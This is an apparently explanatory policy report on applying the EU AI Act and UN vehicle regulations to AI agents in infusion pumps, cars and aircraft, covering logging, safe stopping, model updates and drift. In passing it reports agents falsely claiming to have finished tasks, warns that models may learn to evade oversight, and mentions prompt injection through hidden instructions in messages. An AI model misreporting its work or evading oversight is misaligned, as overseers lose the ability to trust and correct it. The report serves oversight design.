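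Bisconti and Galisai recommend logging the inputs and outputs, the model version, the data it used, and every tool call with its settings and result. They also recommend synchronised clocks and protection against tampering. This list could apply to both a pump and a car, but a car at 110 km/h travels about 30 metres in a second, so it needs far more frequent entries than a pump that changes its rate every few minutes. Pump logs also contain patient data, so privacy law affects how long the hospital may keep them.

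The log should also draw on data from the tools and sensors, not rely on what the agent reports. Nannini and colleagues describe a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked deployed agents. Some of the agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

Aviation's methods are hard to apply to an agent's resistance to malicious instructions. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail, but attackers look for weaknesses, so an agent that resists every attack in a test set, however large, may still fall to a new one. ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on AI cybersecurity, covers prompt injection but contains no requirements that an assessor could test. It would be better to claim a limit on what a successful attack can do. The flight computer could reject any route that needed more fuel than the aircraft carried or passed too low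 over high ground, whether the agent had made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. Aviation authorities would still have to decide which routes count as unsafe and how much protection the pilots' own checks provide.

### Stopping an agent in a moving vehicle

In an office, a person who sees an agent sending the wrong emails can usually halt it at once and sort out any problems later. In a car, a stop command could leave the vehicle stationary in the middle lane of a motorway. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. Stopping an infusion pump may also be dangerous, because some patients need a continuous infusion to maintain their blood pressure and could deteriorate within minutes.

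Article 14 allows for this better than a simple demand for an off switch would, because it calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Each sector has to define that state, since the Article cannot specify it for every product. For the pump, it might be the last rate a nurse approved, with an alarm. For the car, it might mean keeping to the lane and slowing down until the driver takes over or the car reaches a place where it can stop. For the aircraft, the previous route could remain active while the pilots decide what to do.

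The general clause therefore combines two commands that a vehicle maker has to separate. The first takes control away from the agent and should work immediately in every product. The second brings the product to a safe state, which may take a minute or more and requires something else to be in control. A carmaker cannot assume that the driver is ready to take over, particularly if the agent has been driving well for an hour, so the car needs a fallback controller that works without the agent. An assessor should test the handover as carefully as the stop button.

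The command must not pass through the model either. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may learn to evade oversight from examples in its training text or because its training rewarded evasion. They warn that it may then do so even when its prompt forbids it, and conclude that oversight needs external constraints. A car could have a switch that cuts the agent's connection to the steering and brakes.

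Stopping an agent can also interrupt a plan halfway, which is less of a problem with older machines. If the aircraft agent has entered three of seven waypoints when the pilot stops it, the flight computer should discard all three. Nannini and colleagues propose that developers track which planned actions depend on one another, so that a system can hold back one action and those that depend on it while continuing with the rest. This would work well in an office, but the maker of a vehicle would have to show that the remaining actions were safe without the ones held back, and cancelling the whole plan might be simpler.

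### The case for two layers

In each of these cases, the general clause specified the type of control and evidence, while the sector had to supply a number or a safe state. This supports Bisconti and Galisai's two-layer scheme of horizontal standards and sector profiles. They suggest that horizontal standards should contain "hooks", places where a profile can insert its own targets. A railway profile and a clinical profile could then use the same robustness tests with different thresholds.

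If sectors shared tests, laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise across them. A company that sells one model for pumps, cars and aircraft could run many tests once and compare the results with each sector's pass mark. If every sector wrote its own tests, the authorities would find it hard to learn from one another's failures.

One objection to process standards is that a company may satisfy them and still sell an unsafe product. The pump company, for example, could follow EN 18286, write a procedure for choosing an oversight threshold, choose 50 per cent and record its reasons. An auditor who looked only at the procedure might find little wrong. The same objection applies to the proposal for an AI management system in vehicle approval.

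The objection is correct about process standards on their own. For cars, the 1958 Agreement already addresses it by also requiring vehicle tests. In a two-layer scheme, the sector profile would serve the same purpose as the vehicle test. The auditor would reject the pump company's 50 per cent because the clinical profile required more. Assessors would still need process evidence, because nobody can test every situation an agent might meet and because they need some reason to trust the company's next update.

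The scheme fails if the first layer exists without the second, and companies were roughly in that position in early 2025. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) found in *European AI Standards* that most sectors had no established AI standards of their own. The exceptions they noted included BS 30440 for validating AI in healthcare and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles. An aviation standard, ARP6983, was still in preparation.

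Bisconti and Galisai suggest that where nobody knows the right threshold, a standard could require companies to release a system in stages, with guardrails and close monitoring. Software companies often work this way, but type approval makes staged release difficult because the decision covers every unit from the first day of sale. An authority could instead restrict the first approval to certain roads or hospital wards, but it would still need a provisional threshold to decide when to relax the restriction.

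### What companies reported

Kilian and colleagues also interviewed 23 organisations in the EU that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations had between 5 and 4,000 employees and worked in fields such as cars, machinery, medical technology, finance and law. The interviews were qualitative, so they can show which problems companies reported but not how common each problem was.

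One manufacturing firm said it could document its development process clearly but did not know which methods assessors would accept as proof of its system's performance. Critics of process standards raise the same problem. A healthcare company knew that its imaging tools fell under medical device law but was unsure which rules would apply once it added a language component. Companies used to medical device rules were generally more confident about the AI Act than companies in unregulated fields.

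Most of the companies thought they would need about 12 months to comply with a single standard, even with outside help. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, along with 10 to 20 per cent of their managers' time. One medical technology company put the cost of certification above €200,000.

These figures need some caution. The paper has no methods section and often attributes answers to "several" or "most" companies without giving numbers. Interviewees were estimating the cost of standards that did not yet exist, and the list of industries does not mention civil aviation. Kilian heads CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute. High cost estimates support the paper's recommendations for later deadlines and more public funding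 for start-ups. The complaint about missing test methods is easier to believe because Bisconti and Galisai also describe methods for evaluating AI as immature.

The EU has since postponed the deadlines that worried these companies. If the 12-month estimate is roughly right, the pump company has enough time to adopt EN 18286, which became usable more than 21 months before August 2028. But it would have too little time to adopt any standard that the EU cites after August 2027, and it may have to adopt several at once.

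### Where the AI Act fits agents badly

Some of the difficulty comes from the Act itself, so finished standards would not remove it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. They think these assumptions are workable for many conventional AI systems but weak for agents.

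In one experiment, Anthropic let its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude found suitable products, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. An assessor who had tested it only at Anthropic would have approved it based on results that did not hold at the newspaper.

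Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and robustness, which the Act uses as signs of good performance, suit agents poorly, although robustness comes closest. For example, each of the pump's twelve rate changes could have been accurate within its tolerance, even though together they drove the patient's blood pressure up and down all night. The company would have to measure whole episodes of treatment as well as single recommendations, and a clinical profile would have to set limits for both.

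They also criticise the Act's reliance on industry. Companies help to write the standards and have wide discretion in how they comply, which could weaken the limits on agents. Kilian and colleagues offer some support for this worry, reporting that large companies dominate the committees and that American technology and consulting firms often make up most of the participants. The Future Society, a policy organisation, had earlier concluded that the standards would probably not deal fully with the risks of agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati both work there, so the two analyses are not really independent.

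The criticism about boundaries applies less to a certified product than to an office assistant with access to email, files and payments, because the pump company can restrict its agent's tools and memory and run a fixed model inside the pump.

The criticism about oversight is harder for the company to avoid. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. If the nurse has to approve every rate, the agent becomes an adviser again and the hospital loses most of the benefit. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, so the company could argue for fixed limits and alarms instead of constant approval. The notified body would then have to judge whether those limits were adequate for the model it had examined. If the supplier replaced that model, the company could no longer rely on its test results.

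## Deciding when a change needs a new approval

When a supplier replaces the model behind the pump agent, the company has to decide whether the pump on the ward is still the product the notified body examined. Under the AI Act, that depends on whether the change is a substantial modification, a test that will apply to the company from 2 August 2028. Cars, aircraft and machinery have their own rules on changes, but their makers face much the same questions.

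### The legal test

Under Article 3(23), a change to a system after it goes on the market or into service is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15. A change to the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system is also a substantial modification. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider sells no further copies and the same hospital keeps using the system.

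It is unclear whether a change of purpose can also avoid a new approval if it was planned. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, reads the definition as covering only unplanned changes, whether they affect compliance or intended purpose, while Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, treat every change of intended purpose as substantial. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a company that planned a second purpose would normally ask the notified body to assess it from the start.

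The word "affects" is harder to interpret. If it covers any effect, almost every update needs a new assessment. If it covers only changes that make the system non-compliant, the test applies only to products the company could not lawfully sell anyway. Recital 128, which explains the provision, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Schnurr suggests asking whether a change adds functions that create new or greater risks, or significantly affects performance or properties such as bias and robustness. A company could apply this by agreeing with the notified body on an acceptable range for each measured property. An update would then affect compliance if it moved a property out of its range or created a hazard the assessment did not cover.

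Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June 2026. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, companies that adopted the Act early complain that the definition of substantial modification "remains vaguely described".

Schnurr points to the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product law, which lets a maker reuse tests and documents in a new assessment for anything the modification does not affect. If a hospital's own engineers substantially modify the pump agent, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider, with all the duties the company had.

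### Planning changes in advance

Article 43(4) contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the assessment must also have examined them. The notified body could not examine a plan that said only "we may retrain the model from time to time". The pump company would have to specify which data it will use, which tests each new version must pass and what it will do if a version fails. Medical regulators use predetermined change control plans for the same purpose.

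The exception covers only learning systems, but the company can plan ordinary updates too, because the first part of the definition in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes.

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, in nine sections:

1. A general description, including the intended purpose and software versions
2. The design, data, testing and human oversight, with planned changes under point 2(f)
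3. How the system works and how people monitor and control it
4. Why the performance measures suit the system
5. The risk management system
6. Changes the provider makes over the system's life
7. The standards applied
8. The declaration of conformity
9. The plan for monitoring after sale

None of these sections has a heading for an agent's memory or permissions, so the company should add both to its description of the design.

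Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A broad plan costs more to test but saves later assessments. His paper is part of a series published by the research centre CERRE, which received support or input for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Software companies have an interest in broad plans. The notified body should accept only the part of a plan for which the company can show that every version would be safe.

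### Designs already on the market

Under Article 111(2), as the European Union amended it in 2026, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Under Recital 39, having one unit on the market by then is enough, so if the company lawfully sells a single pump before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without additional certification under the Act.

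The recital first makes the grace period depend on the design remaining "unchanged", then says that a "significant change" ends it. A small correction fits neither description. Only the article is binding, and it uses the looser wording, so a small correction should not end the grace period. The amendment does not define "significant", but under recital 177 of the original Act a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

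The same test may still be stricter for an older pump. A change does not normally count if the provider planned it in the first assessment, but a pump sold before the deadline may never have had an AI Act assessment where the provider could plan changes. Retraining that would be routine for a newer pump could therefore bring an older one under the full set of rules.

The grace period gives companies a reason to avoid changing old agents. If the pump company discovers in October 2028 that its model handles one drug badly and replaces the model, the company could have to meet the high-risk rules at once. It would still have to correct a dangerous fault under medical device law, but it might put off a useful improvement. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include pumps meant for public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

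### A procedure for each change

The company could put every change through the same six steps:

1. It records the approved configuration, with a dated copy of everything the approval covers and the test results. Vehicle rules use a software identification number to link a vehicle to its approved software.
2. It names the change and who made it. Schnurr distinguishes changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. The last kind is easy to miss. If a hospital sends the pump's alarms to a central desk instead of the nearest nurse, it changes human oversight without touching the software.
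3. It compares the new use with the intended purpose in the file, including the patients, the drugs and whether the agent advises or acts. Ferrario and Hatherley count a move from decision support to automated decisions as a change of purpose, so the acting version of the pump agent needs its own assessment.
4. It checks whether the plan covers both the kind of change and its size.
5. It checks the effect on each requirement in Articles 8 to 15, and tests the new version against the previous one and the approved one.
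6. It decides and records its reasons. A decision not to seek a new assessment needs particularly good records, because an authority may ask about it years later, after an accident.

The table applies the procedure to six changes in the advisory pump agent.

| Change | Within the approval if | Needs a new assessment if |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | It clarifies wording and every test result stays in range | The agent no longer calls the nurse in cases where it should |
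| New tool | The assessor examined it as part of the tool list | It gives the agent an untested power or source of data that affects safety |
| Retrained weights | The data, method and results match the plan | The plan does not cover them and a result leaves its range |
| Supplier's model update | The plan sets tests for new models and this one passes | The company did not plan for it and safety-related behaviour changes |
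| Accumulated memory | The assessor accepted limits on what memory can alter, and they hold | Memory moves recommendations outside the tested range |
| Changed environment, same software | The new conditions are among those assessed | The new use changes the intended purpose |

According to Nannini and colleagues, whether a change in an agent's tool use needs a new approval depends on what the provider tested and documented. An agent that chooses from a documented list of tools, learns within a single session or retrieves documents is behaving as designed, provided the first assessment covered that behavior.

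The supplier's update is harder to plan for. Schnurr describes a recruitment tool whose vendor swaps in a newer general-purpose model, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy, and concludes that whether this requires a new assessment depends on what the first one anticipated. The pump company could not reasonably ask for approval of any future model, because nobody knows how such a model will fail. It could ask for approval of any model that passes a fixed set of tests, but it designed those tests around the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may have others. It would be safer to limit the plan to minor versions and require a new assessment for each new generation of the model.

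A separate test applies if the company fine-tunes the supplier's model. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model under July 2025 Commission guidance only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning on infusion records would probably not meet that test, but it could still be a substantial modification of the pump agent.

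The law is hard to apply to an agent's memory because memory has no release date. The Blue Guide's test for software depends on whether an update changed the product's functions or performance in a way the maker had not anticipated, whether the hazard changed or the risk rose, and whether somebody made the modified product available. Nannini and colleagues object that memory changes an agent gradually, without anyone distributing it again. Article 43(4) removes part of this difficulty because it applies even when the current user keeps the system, but somebody still has to notice the change.

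Nannini and colleagues recommend taking regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and rules, and continuously comparing its behaviour with what the assessor examined. Otherwise the company cannot tell a real shift from the ordinary variation in a model's answers. They cite a study by Rath that found drift in groups of language-model agents was measurable but did not progress steadily, so a check every three months could miss a sudden decline. They also report that Spain's data protection authority wants strict limits on how long agents retain memory, and a way to erase it. This would help with safety as well as privacy, because a hospital that can erase a pump's memory can return the agent to its approved state. Aviation avoids the problem for now by keeping approved models fixed.

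Article 3(23) often does not apply when only an AI system's surroundings change, because it requires a change to the system itself. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that links AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The risk model's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then work less well, although nobody has altered it, because its vendor validated it on the old risk scores.

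Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, but the patients may be less safe. The alarm vendor must still manage risks and monitor its product. It could prepare by listing every system that feeds data into its product and asking the hospital for notice before any of them changes.

### Choosing a prompt over retraining

A company may try to avoid a new assessment by choosing a change that seems too small to need one. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) suggests that organisations using high-risk AI might alter a model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, so that they can argue they have made no substantial modification, even though the two methods may have the same effect on the system's behaviour. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a strong motive. It presents this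 behaviour as a prediction and acknowledges that little of it had been documented under the EU AI Act at the time of writing.

The argument for treating prompt changes more leniently than retraining is weak in law. Article 3(23) refers to any "change to an AI system", and its test depends on the change's effects, not the engineering method. Schnurr lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may affect compliance. A prompt edit that makes the pump agent recommend higher rates therefore needs the same examination as retraining with the same effect.

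In practice the strategy could still work, because the company or hospital is the first to decide whether a change needs a new approval, and outsiders may never hear about the change. Retraining leaves data, computing bills and a new weights file, but an employee can edit a prompt in a minute and may leave little trace. The company could address this by giving every prompt a version number and running the same safety tests after an edit as after retraining.

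Yew and colleagues describe a related tactic, in which a provider defines the intended purpose very narrowly. A hospital that goes beyond that purpose may then become the provider and take over the legal duties. If the pump company's instructions cover only adults on one ward, but its sales staff promote the pump to the whole hospital, the assessor should question the stated purpose.

### When a changed system is still the same

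The legal test rests on the philosophical puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, in which the owners replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the original wood remains. Philosophers disagree about whether it is still the same ship. If identity depended on parts, every prompt edit would create a new agent, but if it depended only on purpose, the company could replace everything inside the pump without creating a new pump.

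Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, takes a middle position, adapted from work on artefacts by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas. On his account, an AI system remains the same between two dates if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same overall level of success in meeting them, even if all its weights change.

He illustrates this with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the model on new hospital data in overnight updates over about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario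 sides with the clinicians unless the provider had specified the changes in advance and its overall measure could absorb the effects of retraining. His reasoning is close to the Act's, since both treat accuracy as only one of several requirements and both allow planning to preserve the approval.

Ferrario's account requires the same level at both dates, so a marked improvement would create a new system just as a decline would. If regulators used this as a rule, companies might hold back improvements to avoid the paperwork. The result also depends on how somebody combines accuracy, fairness and other qualities into one level. Ferrario offers the account as a way to make such judgements open to inspection, not as a tested compliance procedure.

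Ferrario also points out that the Act has no criterion for deciding whether two systems are the same at a given moment. If two pumps have built up different memories and one gives a dangerous recommendation, an authority has to decide whether to recall the other. The grace period requires the same judgment, because it covers only units of the same "type and model". Ferrario's criterion would treat the pumps as the same system if their function, requirements and level of performance matched. The company could then keep them under one approval, but it would have to measure the performance of pumps in use instead of assuming it was identical.

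### Updates that users do not understand

An update can stay within its approval and still mislead the people who rely on the product. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem update opacity, which arises when expert users cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input.

Their hypothetical example is a system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient locally, transfer the patient or wait. After eight months, new scanner firmware alters the images, so the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly, and the update needs no new assessment. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and doctors who had learned its earlier patterns no longer know when to trust it. Four days later, a doctor unaware of the change follows its recommendation to monitor a patient who should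 have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the provider tell users about an update when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε.

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at first deployment, m(tᵢ) is the same set after update i, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is a threshold set in advance. In the simplest version, the provider calculates Δ by adding up the absolute changes in all the measurements. The threshold has to be stricter than the limit for a new assessment, so that users hear about a change while the system is still within its approval. Doctors would see a short notice on the screen where they work, and auditors would get the full record.

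The rule works only if the provider measures the right things. In the stroke example, average performance barely moved, so the provider would have to track recommendations for elderly patients separately. The original version is the right baseline for deciding on approval, but it suits auditors better than doctors. A doctor used to the eleventh version needs to know how the twelfth differs from it, however far both are from the first.

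### Twelve small losses

Suppose the pump agent warns the nurse of dangerous falls in blood pressure, and the approved version has a sensitivity of 92 per cent, meaning it catches 92 per cent of them. Under the company's rule, each update's sensitivity may be up to 0.5 percentage points lower than that of the version it replaces. After n updates, sensitivity could fall to 92 − 0.5n per cent.

| Update | Sensitivity | Loss against previous version | Loss against approved version | Missed per 1,000 falls |
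|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 92% | – | – | 80 |
| 1 | 91.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 85 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.5 points | 2 points | 100 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 105 |
| 12 | 86% | 0.5 points | 6 points | 140 |

Every update passes, yet the twelfth version misses 75 per cent more dangerous falls than the one the notified body approved. With monthly releases, this takes a year. The fifth update would fail a second rule that no version may be more than 2 points below the approved one.

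Comparing a new version with the approved one is also more reliable. If the company tests two versions on separate samples of 1,000 falls each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the test could easily miss a loss of 0.5 points. The 6-point loss from the approved version is more than four times its standard error. The company should still compare each version with its predecessor, because an abrupt change can confuse nurses even when the new version is as good as the approved one.

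Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification by reference to the initial conformity assessment, in which the notified body assessed a system with 92 per cent sensitivity. It therefore makes more sense to treat the whole difference from that system as the change than to judge each of the twelve updates separately. A company might argue that none of the updates was a substantial modification, since the article refers to "a change" and each one was small, but that reading would let a company avoid a new assessment by dividing one large update into twelve. For the same reason, the baseline should move only when an assessor has examined a new version, not each time the company releases one.

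The company also has to rerun the approved version on current patients. If it only compares today's result with the figure in the original file, it cannot tell whether the agent has got worse or the patients have become harder to assess. It therefore needs a working copy of the approved version for as long as it updates the pump. If a supplier hosts the model remotely, the company would have to secure continued access to that version in the contract before the supplier retires it.

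## Cars: cybersecurity and software updates under UN Regulations 155 and 156

Since January 2021, two regulations under the 1958 Agreement have given carmakers rules for software that changes after sale. UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Neither mentions AI agents, but together they are the closest thing in vehicle type approval to a procedure for changing vehicles already on the road.

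Under both regulations, an authority first examines the manufacturer's organisation and, if satisfied, issues a management-system certificate. The manufacturer needs this certificate before it can get approval for a vehicle type, for which the authority or its technical service checks documents and tests a vehicle. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes both regulations as audit-based, unlike conventional vehicle rules. That description fits most of the work, but the vehicle test is also compulsory.

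Suppose the advisory version of the car agent watches the road and tells the driver when to brake, and the carmaker gives it a new model. The old model warned of stationary traffic 150 metres ahead, but on wet roads the new one warns only at 110 metres. At 110 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 139 metres to stop. That driver would stop about 11 metres short of the traffic with the old model's warning, but would hit it at about 60 km/h with the new one's.

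### Regulation 155: the security certificate

Regulation 155 applies to almost any road vehicle with at least one electronic control unit. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the text published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, the manufacturer must show that it has processes for:

- managing cybersecurity within the company
- identifying the risks to each vehicle type
- assessing, ranking and treating those risks
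- checking that the treatment works
- testing the security of each vehicle type
- keeping the risk assessment up to date
- watching for attacks and weaknesses, responding to them, and reviewing whether existing defences still work
- supplying data that helps to analyse attacks, including failed ones

These processes must cover development, production and the years afterwards, until the last vehicle of the type is no longer in use. The manufacturer must also show how it manages its dependence on suppliers and service providers, which would include a company that hosts the agent's model.

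For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then has to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment and put proportionate defences in place. Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, in seven groups: the company's servers, the vehicle's communication channels, the update process, people who unwittingly help an attacker, external connections such as apps and USB ports, the data and code in the vehicle, and general weaknesses such as outdated encryption. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered every listed threat. The authority or technical service also tests a sample of the documented defences on a vehicle to confirm that they exist, concentrating on the highest risks.

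The list does not name prompt injection, and its closest entries concern information from untrusted sources and messages with malicious content. The manufacturer must also consider other relevant risks, so a carmaker whose agent reads text messages or web pages should include hidden instructions in its assessment. However, an authority that works mainly from the list may not ask about them. In September 2026, the UN working group on cybersecurity and software updates invited its members to consider a general refresh of Annex 5, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online catalogue of UN vehicle-regulation documents.

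The certificate lasts at most three years. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, and confirm that its defences still work. If the authority finds the report or the response inadequate, it can withdraw the certificate. When a certificate expires or is withdrawn, this counts as a modification of every vehicle approval that relied on it. The authority can withdraw those approvals if the manufacturer no longer meets the conditions for them.

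It is less clear how these duties work once production ends. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 what legal basis they have, which authority they involve, and what happens to the safety of vehicles whose manufacturer has closed. If a carmaker went out of business, there might be nobody left to monitor the agent or pay for its hosted model.

### Regulation 156: one update, step by step

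The carmaker in the example wants to send the new model over the air to cars that customers already own. Before releasing it, the carmaker has to identify the cars that will receive it, confirm that the model is compatible with their hardware and software, and find out which other systems depend on the agent.

The manufacturer must then assess whether the update affects any type-approved system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) lists three things to consider: whether entries in the approval's information package need to change, whether the test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its approval.

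The result depends on how the car uses the agent. If the agent only speaks to the driver, the carmaker can argue that no approved system has changed. In slides on AI and vehicle regulation, Abate (2021) counted steering, brakes and driver assistance as relevant to type approval, but not speech recognition or infotainment. An agent that talks about braking has features of both groups. Even if no approved system has changed, Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to record whether an update affects any other system needed for safe operation or changes the functions the vehicle had when it was registered. But that assessment can stay in the company's files without leading to a new test.

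Suppose instead that the agent's output also triggers the collision warning required by Regulation 152 on automatic emergency braking. The technical service tested that warning with the old model, so the test results no longer cover the car. The carmaker must then notify the authority, which can accept that the existing approval still holds or ask for further tests before extending it. This system relies heavily on the carmaker's first assessment, because the authority considers an extension only for the updates that the carmaker brings to it. The authority can review other updates when it audits the company, but drivers may have been using them for months by then.

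The software identification number, or RXSWIN, links the software in a car to its approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* gives the example of RX79SWIN for software covered by Regulation 79 on steering, so the emergency-braking software would have an RX152SWIN. The manufacturer defines the number and keeps a register of the software versions it covers and their hash values, which are short codes used to detect changes to a file. An inspector can read the number, or the corresponding software versions, through the car's diagnostic port.

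Under the original version of Regulation 156, the number has to change only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. An inspector would therefore see a new number after the update to the collision warning, but the same number after the update to the spoken advice. In *Software update management systems according UNECE R156*, the testing company UL recommends the stricter practice of using a unique number for each software version in each vehicle type.

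The numbering rules are still unsettled. In November 2025 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts these regulations, approved a revised Regulation 156 with new provisions on the number, by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The regulations on emergency braking (152) and car braking (13-H) also need changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) summarises a draft that would add provisions on software identification to 13 regulations, including these two. In September 2026 the responsible UN working party postponed the draft to its next session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*. That month, Japan asked whether a manufacturer could make approval-relevant updates at all under a regulation that did not yet refer to the numbering rules.

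Updating cars that customers already own is also difficult, because type approval governs vehicles before sale and national registration law governs them afterwards. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed this as an open problem and called for countries to harmonise their laws so that registered vehicles could receive updates that affect their approval. The same draft on 13 regulations would allow separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones. It would also keep an approval open after production ends if the manufacturer plans more updates. The Netherlands had concerns about both ideas at the September meeting. The working group's draft mandate runs until November 2029.

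The carmaker must protect the update file against tampering, and the car must have enough power to finish installing it. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing an update while driving would be unsafe, the carmaker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the installation is complete.

Before installation, the user must be able to learn the update's purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long the update will take, which functions will be unavailable and how to install it safely. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded and what changed. In the example, a message about "improved hazard warnings" might satisfy these rules without telling drivers that they now have 40 metres less warning. Ferrario and Hatherley's update opacity can therefore occur even when the carmaker has informed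 every user.

Finally, the carmaker must keep a record of each update that states the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of them have type approval, whether the update affects the requirements for those systems, and whether the carmaker asked for approval. The record must also describe how to install the update and confirm that the installation is safe and secure and that the update passed verification and validation. After a crash, investigators could use this record to see what the carmaker had known about the new model. But Regulation 156 sets no minimum standard for the quality of an agent's advice, so a carmaker might have validated the average warning distance across all weathers without checking wet roads separately.

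### Changes that neither regulation covers well

The table applies both regulations to the agent that advises on braking.

| Change | Regulation 155 | Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| New model in the car, spoken advice only | Covers the security of the file and the update channel | Requires an assessment and records, but probably no extension |
| New model in the car that also triggers the required collision warning | Covers the same security questions | Requires an extension if the old tests no longer apply |
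| An attacker replaces the model file | Covers this directly | Requires protection against tampering |
| An attacker hides instructions in a message the agent reads | Covers this if the risk assessment includes it | Outside its scope, since the software stays the same |
| A supplier replaces a remotely hosted model | Covers the supplier's security, but not the quality of its model | Probably outside its scope, since the car receives no file |
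| The agent's memory grows with use | Relevant only if an attacker exploits it | Probably outside its scope, since nobody sends an update |

The most serious gap concerns models hosted on a supplier's servers. An online copy of Regulation 156, Glama's *un-r156.json*, defines a software update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", and its execution as installing and activating a downloaded update. When a supplier replaces a model on its own servers, the car downloads nothing, so the files, hash values and identification number in the car stay the same. The driver gets no notice, even though the braking advice may have changed.

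The references to downloading and installing make it difficult for an authority to read the definitions broadly enough to treat the supplier's server as part of the vehicle's electronic control system. Regulation 155 helps only a little, because a supplier's good-faith release of a new model is not an attack. For now, the carmaker would have to control these changes itself, through a contract that freezes the hosted version and a company rule that any change to it be handled as an update, with the same assessment, records and notice to drivers.

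New tools are easier to deal with. Regulation 155 defines a vehicle type partly by its external interfaces, and the carmaker must report any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or documentation. If the carmaker let the agent search the web, it would probably have to report the change, since web search gives attackers a new way to reach the agent. The authority would then check whether the connection was secure, but this regulation would give it no reason to check whether the search results made the agent's advice better or worse.

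Another company might sell the agent as a device to fit in existing cars. The UK has proposed that authorities approve some electronic components separately under Regulation 155. Its August 2026 draft was limited to components that only draw power from the vehicle or read its data through approved interfaces. An advisory agent could qualify if it warned the driver through its own loudspeaker, but one that operated the brakes could not. That limit seems sensible for security, although a device that only reads data can still give dangerous advice.

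### Evidence on costs and safety

According to Zastrow's slides, Regulation 155 applies in the EU from 6 July 2022 for new vehicle types and from 7 July 2024 for all new registrations. The EU had not yet settled its dates for Regulation 156. For trailers, *What is R156?* by the supplier Haldex gives July 2024 for new types and July 2026 for new registrations.

Several older models left the EU market as the second date for Regulation 155 approached. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of its 718 sports car there in 2024, but kept selling the Macan elsewhere. Volkswagen had already ended production of the Up!, a small car that would have needed a new electronic architecture. These decisions are good evidence that compliance was expensive for old designs.

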